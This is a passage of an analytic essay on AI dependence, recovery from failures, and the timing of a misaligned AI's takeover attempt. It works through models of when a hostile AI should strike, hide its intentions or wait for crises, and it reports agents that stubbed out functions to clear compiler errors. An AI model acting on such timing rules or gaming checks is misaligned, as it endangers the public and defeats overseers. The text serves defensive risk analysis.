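Suppose a leading company builds a model in January 2027 that could help a novice break into a power grid, and an ordinary laptop can run an equally capable model by January 2029. Grid companies then have two years to replace weak equipment, use the new model to find flaws in their networks, and plan how they would recover from an attack. Toner suggests two ways to lengthen this buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability by keeping new models private for longer. Better forecasts can help companies start preparing earlier, and she welcomes trials in which AI companies measure how much their models would help someone make a biological weapon.

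Toner proposes adaptation as a strategy against criminals and terrorists. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several threats arrive within a few years, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against a takeover, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Society would also have much less time to prepare for a takeover. Criminals have to wait for a capability to spread, but a misaligned AI could be the first system to have it, in which case forecasts would be the only warning.

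*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, proposes speeding up the AI applications that would help most with dangers of this size. Some would help people anticipate and understand problems. For example, an assistant could help officials make sense of a fast-moving crisis. Others would help groups cooperate, for instance by automating negotiations. Still others would reduce a particular risk directly, by improving information security or automating AI safety research.

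An assistant like this might have helped the officials in the European exercises make more of their warning usable. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that safety techniques might keep up with more complex AI if people automate safety research early enough relative to research that makes AI more capable. But companies probably have stronger commercial reasons to automate capabilities research first.

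### A year's work in 11 days

Some evidence that AI can shorten rebuilding comes from Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Its programmers wrote it in Zig, a language in which they had to manage memory themselves, and their mistakes kept causing crashes. Another language, Rust, catches many of these mistakes before a program runs. In May 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days.

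Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so the agents were roughly 33 times faster. The agents cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner created Bun and now works for its owner, Anthropic, so he has an interest in the result. But he may have underestimated how long the engineers would take. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that a rewrite planned for nine months can easily take 18, because programmers keep adding features to the old version.

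Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, and two others looked for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning. Up to 64 copies worked at once. At first they interfered with each other's work, and later some dealt with compiler errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders. Sumner fixed such problems by changing the instructions rather than the code.

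Sumner accepted the new version once it had passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. The tests missed 19 bugs that have since been found. One occurred because a step the program needed was inside a type of check that Rust leaves out of the finished product, so a feature that worked in debugging failed for users. Sumner's team fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) examined Anthropic's coding product and concluded that it was running on the Rust version.

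The reviewers were copies of the Claude model that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots. The tests were a more independent check because they existed before the translation and worked with either language. The old code also showed exactly what the new code had to do, and the old version kept running during the work.

A hospital that had to replace a hostile ordering system might have none of these advantages. It would need its own reliable description of a correct order. If the hostile AI had written that description, a replacement could pass every test based on it and still order the wrong drugs.

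### Repairing flaws in software

AI can also repair software flaws before anyone exploits them. AI Resilience's *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* names automated patching among the defensive technologies that society should develop. Bun's team already does some of this. A program called a fuzzer feeds strange input to Bun until something breaks, then passes the bug to Claude, which reproduces it and proposes a fix for a person to review. By July 2026 the fuzzer had run Bun's parsers, the parts that read input, 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes, few enough for people to review carefully.

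In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held a more independent test, the final of a contest between automated systems. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used software. The systems found 54 of them and repaired 43, taking about 45 minutes on average to submit a fix.

However, a fix protects only the computers it is installed on. Microsoft released one for the flaw that the WannaCry worm exploited about two months before the worm spread in May 2017. WannaCry still disrupted hospitals across England because many of their computers had not received the update. Writing that fix in 45 minutes would have made little difference to those hospitals.

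### Where people set the pace

The same thing happens inside software companies when AI speeds up some of the work and people still do the rest. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The officer measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that somebody normally reviews before they take effect. The engineers reached the target after ten months.

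By then the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which human reviewers wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and much of the extra work was approved without comment.

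Quality did not obviously suffer, since engineers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. He and colleagues caution, however, that this measure misses problems that build up slowly. Scientific American describes studies in which developers using AI released more software but worked longer hours and fixed problems after release.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public code for AI research and development from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes that showed no sign of AI. For developers who ran fleets of agents, the rate fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. That starting rate was already unusually low, but the fall is still large, and it affects code that people would need to understand if they had to repair or replace an AI.

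Reviewing is only one of the steps that follow writing code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together raised the number of changes they recorded by 180 per cent, but the projects they worked on by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. More new apps appeared in app stores, but people didn't use new apps more than before.

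Demirer and colleagues explain this with the same kind of production function that economists used for German gas. At each stage, developers combine the work from the previous stage with effort of their own, and the estimated elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. When the elasticity *σ* is below 1, even an unlimited supply of work from the previous stage can multiply a stage's output by at most

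(1 − *θ*)^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

where *θ* measures how strongly output responds to that supply. With their estimate of 0.75 for *θ*, the limit is about 1.59. Unlimited free code would therefore raise output at the next stage by no more than 59 per cent, and at the stage after that by no more than 32 per cent, if people put in the same effort as before. These limits loosen when AI takes over the later stages too. The newest agents already write and submit whole pull requests, and Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow.

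A recovery has similar stages. Suppose it takes 20 days, with 16 days of technical work and 4 days of deciding, checking and installing. If AI did the technical work 16 times as fast, recovery would take 5 days, but even an instantaneous AI could not reduce it below 4. The GitHub figures may understate how useful AI would be in a recovery. Restoring a water supply doesn't require polishing an app or finding customers for it, and managers could skip some approvals in an emergency. But people would have the most reason to keep reviewing the AI's work if they didn't know whether they could trust it.

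AI may also help least with the oldest systems. At the company that He and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance. Many essential services run on old software, such as the COBOL programs that delayed New Jersey's unemployment benefits.

Companies could respond to these bottlenecks in ways that deepen their dependence on AI. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood calls smaller teams an obvious first step, but they would leave fewer people to carry on without AI. Eastwood also suggests that a company could instead keep all its developers and take on more projects. It would then have more of the people it needed in a crisis, provided they still understood the code.

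### When the help is missing

The main objection to the optimistic case is that AI may be unavailable or untrustworthy during the failure it is supposed to repair. A hypothetical drug wholesaler holds 30 days of stock. Its staff once needed 20 days to restore its ordering system after a failure. The wholesaler now relies on AI for repairs, and most of those staff have left. Recovery now takes 5 days with the AI and 60 days without it.

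| Situation | Time to recover | Margin with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 days | +10 days |
| Now, with the repair AI | 5 days | +25 days |
| Now, without the repair AI | 60 days | −30 days |

If the repair AI is available in a share *p* of failures, average recovery is shorter than before when

5*p* + 60(1 − *p*) < 20

which means that *p* must be more than about 73 per cent. At 90 per cent, the average is 10.5 days, little more than half of what it was. Yet the wholesaler once recovered from every failure before its stock ran out, and now it runs out in one failure in ten. A manager who tracked the average would report a great improvement.

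An overall figure for availability can be misleading too, because the AI may be hardest to get when the wholesaler needs it most. Suppose 95 out of 100 failures are ordinary faults, and the repair AI is available in 99 per cent of them. In the other five, something is wrong with AI itself, and the repair AI is available only 10 per cent of the time. The repair AI is then available in almost 95 per cent of all failures, and recovery takes 8 days on average. But when AI is the problem, the wholesaler runs out of stock nine times out of ten.

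The repair AI could be unavailable for ordinary reasons. It might run in the same data centre as the system that failed, or its supplier might not have enough computing capacity for every customer who needed it that week. An AI that shared the failed system's hidden flaw could be worse than no help. If the staff followed its advice for ten days before they realised it was wrong, they would recover after 70 days instead of 60.

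The optimists have a good answer for functions that were already fragile. If the wholesaler had only 15 days of stock, it would have run out in every failure before it had AI, because its staff took 20 days to recover. Now it recovers in time whenever the AI is available. A poor district with no engineers, or a small company that never had a backup, may have little to lose by relying on AI for repairs. Dependence is most dangerous where people could cope without AI but gave up that ability because the AI was so much faster.

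### Keeping the help independent

An organisation could ask a different company's model to make the repairs. This would protect it if the original supplier went bankrupt or sent out a faulty update, but less so if both models had the same flaw. The two systems would also need separate computers and networks, because a repair AI on the same network as a hostile one might take instructions from it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) warns that agents on shared infrastructure can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't reveal. In the Hugging Face attack, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

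A copy of a model on a disconnected computer would work without the internet, and no supplier could withdraw it. It would probably be less capable than the newest models, but it would not have to match them. If an offline model let the wholesaler recover in 25 days instead of 60, the wholesaler's stock would last long enough, even though recovery with the best AI could take only 5 days.

The falling costs that Toner describes make offline copies more practical, since a laptop may soon run a model that needed a cluster two years earlier. They also end the adaptation buffer, because attackers can buy the same laptops. A stored copy could still be misaligned, so an older model that people have tested for years, and that is too weak to deceive them easily, may be a better choice than a recent one.

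People can also use AI in ways that leave them more able to work without it. Sumner chose a translation that closely followed the old code so that his team could still maintain the program, although a freer rewrite might have made better use of Rust. He and Claude wrote down the rules for the translation. He checked that the reviewing agents were catching errors and read much of the code himself, though one person could hardly have read a million new lines closely in 11 days. Learners can ask an AI for explanations instead of finished work, as some programmers did in Anthropic's trial.

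The wholesaler could have AI write a manual for ordering by hand, list every supplier's telephone number, and invent practice emergencies for new clerks. The wholesaler could then switch the AI off for a day and have the clerks work from the printed manual. This test would have a good chance of revealing any mistakes by the AI, accidental or deliberate, while there was still time to correct them.

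Much of what Toner and Forethought recommend could likewise be finished before a crisis. A vaccine that scientists developed with AI still works after the AI is gone, and a repaired flaw stays repaired, unless the AI hid a new one in the repair. If the wholesaler used AI to find suppliers for another 30 days of stock, it would have 60 days in all, just enough to recover without AI. The extra stock would tie up money every year, while relying on the repair AI would seem to cost nothing until that AI was unavailable.

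## An adversary that chooses its moment

A hospital's stock of drugs rises with each delivery and falls until the next. An accidental failure could come at any point in this cycle, but a hostile AI could wait for the lowest point. Suppose the stock moves evenly between 6 and 14 days' supply, and clerks need 7 days to restore ordering by hand. An accidental failure has a one in eight chance of coming when the hospital has less than 7 days' supply. An AI that places the orders would know the stock every morning and could act when it fell to 6 days' supply. If the AI also waited until so many clerks were on holiday that recovery took 9 days, the hospital would go 3 days without drugs.

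Timing matters even more when several services have to fail together. If three services each ran low an eighth of the time, independently, all three would be low on about one day in 512. An engineer planning for accidents might reasonably ignore that day, but an adversary could wait for it, perhaps for a year or two. It could also make such a day more likely, as Gazprom did in 2021 by keeping German gas storage nearly empty.

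Waiting is also risky for the adversary, because somebody may discover it or fix the weakness it relies on. How long it should wait depends on how that risk compares with the benefit of a better moment.

### When to use a secret weakness

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev asked when the owner of a cyber "resource" should use it. A resource is a means of exploiting a weakness in a target's computers, such as a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. Using it may reveal it, so the owner might do better to save it for something important. Their model has four main quantities:

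- The *stakes*, *s*, are how much the owner would gain by using the resource in the present situation. The owner knows today's stakes, but knows only how likely different stakes are in future.
- *Stealth*, *S*, is the probability that the resource will still work next year if the owner uses it now.
- *Persistence*, *P*, is the probability that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it now.
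- The *threshold*, *T*, is the lowest stakes at which the owner will use it. This is separate from the takeover threshold.

The value of the resource is then

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × (*G*(*T*) + *wSV*) + (1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)) × *wPV*

where Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) is the probability that the stakes reach the threshold, *G*(*T*) is the average gain when they do, and *w* is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now. The first half of the formula covers years when the owner uses the resource, and the second half covers years when the owner waits.

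Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set each year by the roll of a six-sided die. An owner with a threshold of 5 gains 5.5 on average from each use, but acts in only a third of years. With *w* at 0.9 and stealth at half of persistence, the best threshold is 1 when persistence is 0.1, so the owner should act whatever the stakes. It rises to 4 when persistence is 1. Greater stealth lowers the best threshold, because an owner who can use a resource repeatedly has little reason to save it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the threshold falls from 3 to 1 as stealth rises from 0.1 to 0.8.

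An adversary has more reason to wait when stealth is low, when persistence is high, and when a few rare situations matter far more than ordinary ones. Persistence can be very high in practice. Over three years, researchers independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of flaws that others had found in Chrome and Firefox.

China's restriction of rare-earth exports in 2010 is the closest of their cases to dependence on AI. China controlled 97 per cent of world exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. Other countries had closed their own production because the Chinese supply was cheaper. On 21 September, during a dispute over a trawler captain whom Japan had detained, China stopped its exports. Japan released him within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China could no longer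 use the same threat. The model suggests that China should have waited for a more important dispute. An AI that exploited a society's dependence for a small gain might likewise give people time to find alternatives.

Such cases illustrate the model but are weak tests of it, because Axelrod and Iliev had to judge the stakes, stealth and persistence after the event. They think Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had low persistence because it relied on four previously unknown flaws. It was also stealthy, and kept the plant's control panel from showing that the centrifuges had changed speed. Low persistence and high stealth both favour early use, so the case fits the model, but we can't tell from it which mattered more.

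### A single attempt at takeover

The same formula can describe an AI that gets one chance to take control. The calculations here are new, since Axelrod and Iliev wrote about human attackers. A failed takeover attempt would probably reveal the AI and lead people to remove it, so stealth is 0. Persistence is the probability that the AI will still exist next year, with the same goals and the same opportunity. If *w* is 0.9 and the stakes are again equally likely to be 1 to 6, the opportunity has these values:

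| Persistence | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 3 | *T* = 4 | *T* = 5 | *T* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **3.50** | 3.49 | 3.30 | 2.89 | 2.24 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 3.50 | 3.85 | 4.11 | **4.20** | 3.99 | 3.08 |
| 1.0 | 3.50 | 3.92 | 4.29 | 4.55 | **4.58** | 4.00 |

An AI with a persistence of 0.3 should act at once, though it would lose almost nothing by passing over the worst years. With a persistence of 0.9, it should wait for stakes of at least 4, and with 1.0, for stakes of at least 5. The AI with a persistence of 0.9 would still have about a 91 per cent chance of making its attempt before losing the opportunity.

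If a takeover were feasible mainly during wars, pandemics or large cyberattacks, as in Christiano's scenario of correlated failure, then assuming equally likely stakes of 1 to 6 would understate the value of waiting. Suppose the six possible stakes are instead 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. At a persistence of 0.9, the AI should wait for stakes of 16 or 32, and at 1.0 it should wait for 32. Even at 0.3, it should not act in years when the stakes are only 1 or 2.

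How often the stakes change also matters. An opportunity with a 90 per cent chance of lasting each month has only a 28 per cent chance of lasting a year. If the stakes from 1 to 6 changed once a year, an AI with this opportunity should act immediately. If they changed every month, it should wait for a 5 or a 6, which would come up about once every three months. A hospital's supplies reach a low point that often, but national crises are less frequent.

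### If dependence keeps growing

Axelrod and Iliev's model draws the stakes independently each year. With growing dependence on AI, each year's opportunity would probably resemble the last but usually be a little better. Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object to the model's assumption of independence. They also think it defines stakes too vaguely and leaves out losses, such as the diplomatic damage when a target discovers an attack.

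In their version, the value of using a cyberweapon at time *τ* is

*V*(*τ*) = *P*^*τ* *w*^*τ* *G*(*τ*) + Σ *w*^*t* (E[*G*(*t*)] *S*^(*t*−*τ*) + E[*L*(*t*)] (1 − *S*^(*t*−*τ*)))

where *G* is the gain, *L* is the loss (a negative number), E means the expected value, and the sum covers every period after *τ*. The first part is the immediate gain, reduced by the delay and by the risk that the weapon stops working before the attacker uses it. The sum adds later gains if the weapon stays hidden and later losses if it doesn't.

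Paulson and Griffin then let the gain follow a random walk, so that it rose or fell by a fixed amount each period with equal probability. They simulated 10,000 walks of ten periods, with persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.2. When the gain changed by 5 each period, the last date was typically the best time to act. When it changed by 50, the best time was usually about one period after the start. Early use brings losses for longer, which matters less when the gains can be very large.

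The simulations identified the best date by looking back over each complete random walk, which no attacker could do. The results therefore show when the best opportunity tended to occur, but not how an attacker could recognise it. In the simulation of the rare-earth case, the gain had an 80 per cent chance of rising each period and a 20 per cent chance of falling, and the last date was best about half the time. Of the simulations, this one is probably closest to a society that keeps handing work to AI.

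For a single attempt whose value grows predictably, there is a simple rule that an AI could follow. It should wait another year if

*G*(next year) / *G*(this year) > 1 / (*wP*)

With *w* and *P* both at 0.9, the value of an attempt must grow by more than about 23 per cent a year to justify waiting. Suppose growing dependence raises the AI's chance of success by 10 percentage points a year, starting at 10 per cent. Going from 10 to 20 per cent doubles the value, so the AI waits. Going from 40 to 50 per cent raises it by 25 per cent, which is just enough to justify waiting. Going from 50 to 60 per cent raises it by only 20 per cent, so the AI makes its attempt when its chance of success reaches 50 per cent.

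With persistence at 0.5, the AI would act immediately despite a 90 per cent chance of failure, because even doubling the value in a year would not be enough to justify waiting. By the time a patient AI acted, society would therefore be far more dependent on it than if the AI had been in a hurry. But even a patient AI might not wait until it was sure to win.

### Now or never

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, finds that a misaligned AI should either confront people immediately or never do so. In his model, the AI receives a reward of 1 in each period that it keeps running under human control, and people shut it down with probability *p* each period. If it confronts them, it always succeeds, losing *C* once and then receiving the reward in every later period. A reward one period later is worth *γ* times as much as a reward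 now.

An AI that stays cooperative expects a total of 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)), while one that confronts people gets *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. Confrontation therefore pays if

*C* < *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))

With *γ* at 0.99 and *p* at 0.01, the right-hand side is 99 − 50.25, or 48.75. The AI should confront people if it would lose less than about 48.75 periods' reward by doing so. With *γ* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.1, the limit is only about 3.74, because a less patient AI gives less weight to the future rewards it would secure.

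The AI has no reason to delay because its situation never changes. If confrontation will be worthwhile tomorrow, it is worthwhile today, and waiting only adds a risk of shutdown. Paulson and Griffin similarly find that when gains and losses are constant, the only sensible choices are immediate use or no use at all. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if waiting raised the chance of success or reduced the losses involved.

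A very small improvement in the chance of success can change whether an AI should act now or wait. Suppose an attempt does not itself reduce the AI's payoff, but has only a 60 per cent chance of success, and the AI gets nothing if it fails. With *γ* at 0.99 and *p* at 0.01, an immediate attempt is worth 59.4. If the chance of success will still be 60 per cent next period, waiting one period is worth 59.2, so the AI should act now. If the chance will be 61 per cent, waiting is worth 60.2. A rise of one percentage point per period would therefore be enough to make this AI wait, and society's growing dependence on AI might produce such a rise.

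Dependence could also make waiting safer for the AI, giving it less reason to fight. If people became reluctant to switch the AI off and *p* fell from 0.01 to 0.001, the AI would gain from confrontation only if it lost less than about 8 periods' reward in the process, down from 48.75. People would still be relying on an AI that could turn against them if circumstances changed, even though the arrangement might look like successful coexistence.

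### Whether an AI could afford to wait

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that a misaligned AI might be very patient. Software doesn't age, so a few decades might seem unimportant to it. Meanwhile, people would come to depend on it for energy, telecommunications, finance, healthcare and supply chains. By the time it acted openly, they would have little ability to resist.

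In the timing models, Yampolskiy's AI would have a persistence close to 1 and discount the future very little. But even if a program can run for centuries, its developers might retrain it and change its goals, perhaps by accident, or abandon it because a competitor had built something better. An AI that wanted its present goals fulfilled would gain little if a successor with different goals took control. It might therefore attempt a takeover much earlier than people expect, while it was still worse than humans at many tasks.

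These risks accumulate. Suppose an AI has an 80 per cent chance each year of keeping its goals through retraining, a 70 per cent chance of remaining in use, and a 90 per cent chance of hiding its intentions. If the risks are independent, its persistence, meaning the chance that it does all three in a given year, is about 0.5. If it has only one attempt and the stakes range from 1 to 6, it should act whenever the stakes are at least 2.

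The AI might be able to reduce some of these risks. If it learned to protect its goals during training before it was capable of a takeover, retraining would no longer force it to hurry. It might also accept a successor whose goals were similar enough to its own. Nobody knows how easy either would be, so relying on an AI to feel rushed would be a mistake.

Competition between AI systems could also push an AI to act sooner. Carlsmith points out that the first superintelligent AI might face powerful rivals at other companies, along with older models that its own developer uses to monitor it. If a rival could take control first, waiting would be riskier for the AI. But AI systems that cooperated might need to wait until enough of them were in position.

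An AI that can't wait has alternatives to attempting a takeover. It could trade with people, ask for legal rights, or try to persuade them that its goals were worthwhile. Carlsmith compares its decision to that of an employee thinking about stealing from her company. She would consider what she could gain, her chance of getting away with it, and what would happen if she were caught, but also whether she objected to stealing and how good her life would be if she stayed honest. The timing models leave out most of these considerations. An AI with a tolerable alternative and a strong aversion to failure might never attempt a takeover with only an even chance of success.

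### When people might act first

Humans can also choose when to fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model of war to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Each side can fight for all of the disputed resources or accept a share of them. If war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources and humans had a 70 per cent chance of winning, they would gain an average of 56 per cent by fighting (0.7 × 0.8). If their chance of winning later fell to 30 per cent, they would gain an average of only 24 per cent. Humans who expected this decline would have a reason to fight early, unless the AI could credibly promise not to use its growing strength to demand better terms.

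The stronger the AI expects to become, the more it gains by waiting, but it may strike early if it thinks people are about to strike first. Goldstein compares this to preventive war between countries, such as Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. An off switch may not solve the problem, because the AI would lose power by agreeing to one. Saklakov also concludes that peace cannot be stable if the AI loses nothing by confronting people and both sides know it, because people will try to shut it down first.

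A misaligned AI would have good reason to hide its misalignment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that experts disagree about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it gained control, and warns that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments and companies complacent. Dependence would give them another reason to wait, because it would make a shutdown more disruptive. A society could therefore miss its best chance to act even if it understood the argument for acting early.

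### Access held for a crisis

Human attackers appear to hold access to infrastructure for later use. In February 2024, American security agencies and their allies reported on Volt Typhoon, a group of hackers they linked to the Chinese government. The group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water providers in the United States and kept access to some for at least five years. The hackers used stolen passwords and the networks' own administrative tools, which made them harder to tell apart from ordinary staff.

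The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services during a major crisis or a war with the United States. They based this partly on its targets, which didn't fit ordinary espionage. China denied involvement. The suspected attack never came, so the purpose of the break-ins remains an inference. But the agencies had clear evidence that intruders could stay in important networks for years.

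If a break-in had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, about 59 per cent of break-ins would last five years. At 30 per cent, only about one in 400 would. The agencies' five-year figure describes some of the longest-lasting cases, so we can't infer the average from it. But an attacker with access to many networks needs only some of that access to last.

Volt Typhoon also had an advantage that a misaligned AI might lack. If one hacker retired, another could use the same stolen passwords and follow the same orders. An AI would need some way to keep itself running, or successors that shared its goals. But if an organisation had given the AI legitimate access, it would not have to break in, unlike Volt Typhoon.

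### Whether current models can plan this far ahead

*The AI Risk Spectrum* uses the established term *treacherous turn* for the moment when an AI that has behaved well while it was weak stops cooperating. It argues that current systems already have the abilities such a turn would combine, since they can deceive, understand their circumstances and plan strategically. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites early experiments in which language models, in a sense, faked signs of alignment because of long-run goals. It warns that a more capable AI might have copied itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down by the time people uncovered such behaviour.

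These are reasons to take the possibility of a patient AI seriously, but they don't show that any current model has kept a secret plan for years. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents can plan, act on their plans and care about consequences, at least in weak forms. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider ways to seize power, or whether their goals extend far enough into the future to make doing so worthwhile. The ability to write a sensible ten-year business plan doesn't show that a model is pursuing long-term goals of its own.

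Most commercial tasks are also fairly short, and Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build AI with unlimited time horizons. But some useful tasks, such as managing a pension, last years, and a model could acquire long-term goals that its developers never intended. For example, it might interpret an instruction to be harmless as a duty to minimise harm in the far future.

The incidents of 2026 involved much shorter periods. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days, and completing a task that would take a person a week is still very different from pursuing a goal through years of retraining. But the lack of a known long-term plan is only weak reassurance, because a model that was waiting successfully would leave little evidence. Axelrod and Iliev similarly argue that the target of a human attacker would be wrong to judge its vulnerability by what it sees when the stakes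 are low.

### Making it harder to wait

The timing models suggest that people could reduce the harm of an attack by making sure the attacker's opportunities don't last as long. Axelrod and Iliev describe this effect in the market for software flaws. When more people search for flaws, each flaw is less likely to stay secret. It is therefore worth less, and its owner should use it sooner and for less important purposes.

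Frequent audits, retraining and changes of model might have a similar effect on a misaligned AI. In the example with stakes from 1 to 6, reducing its persistence from 0.9 to 0.3 would make it act at once instead of waiting for stakes of at least 4. The average stakes at the time of its attempt would fall from 5 to 3.5, or from 24 to 15 if the stakes could be as high as 32. An early attempt would also be more likely to come before the point of no return, while people could still respond and learn from it.

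These measures could provoke a takeover attempt that would otherwise never have happened. An AI that knew its developers planned to replace it on 1 June would have a deadline. Developers could avoid this by keeping the date from the AI, or by reducing its access before it learned of the decision. Both would be difficult if the same AI managed their calendars and computers.

People could also make an AI's best moment to strike less advantageous. Hospitals could avoid letting their stocks run low at the same time, and governments could give AI less authority during a crisis instead of more. The hospital with 6 to 14 days of drugs could keep another 5 days' supply in a locked room, recorded only on paper, where the ordering AI couldn't read it. If the AI struck when its records showed 6 days of stock, the hospital would actually have 11, enough to last the 9 days the clerks needed to restore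 ordering.
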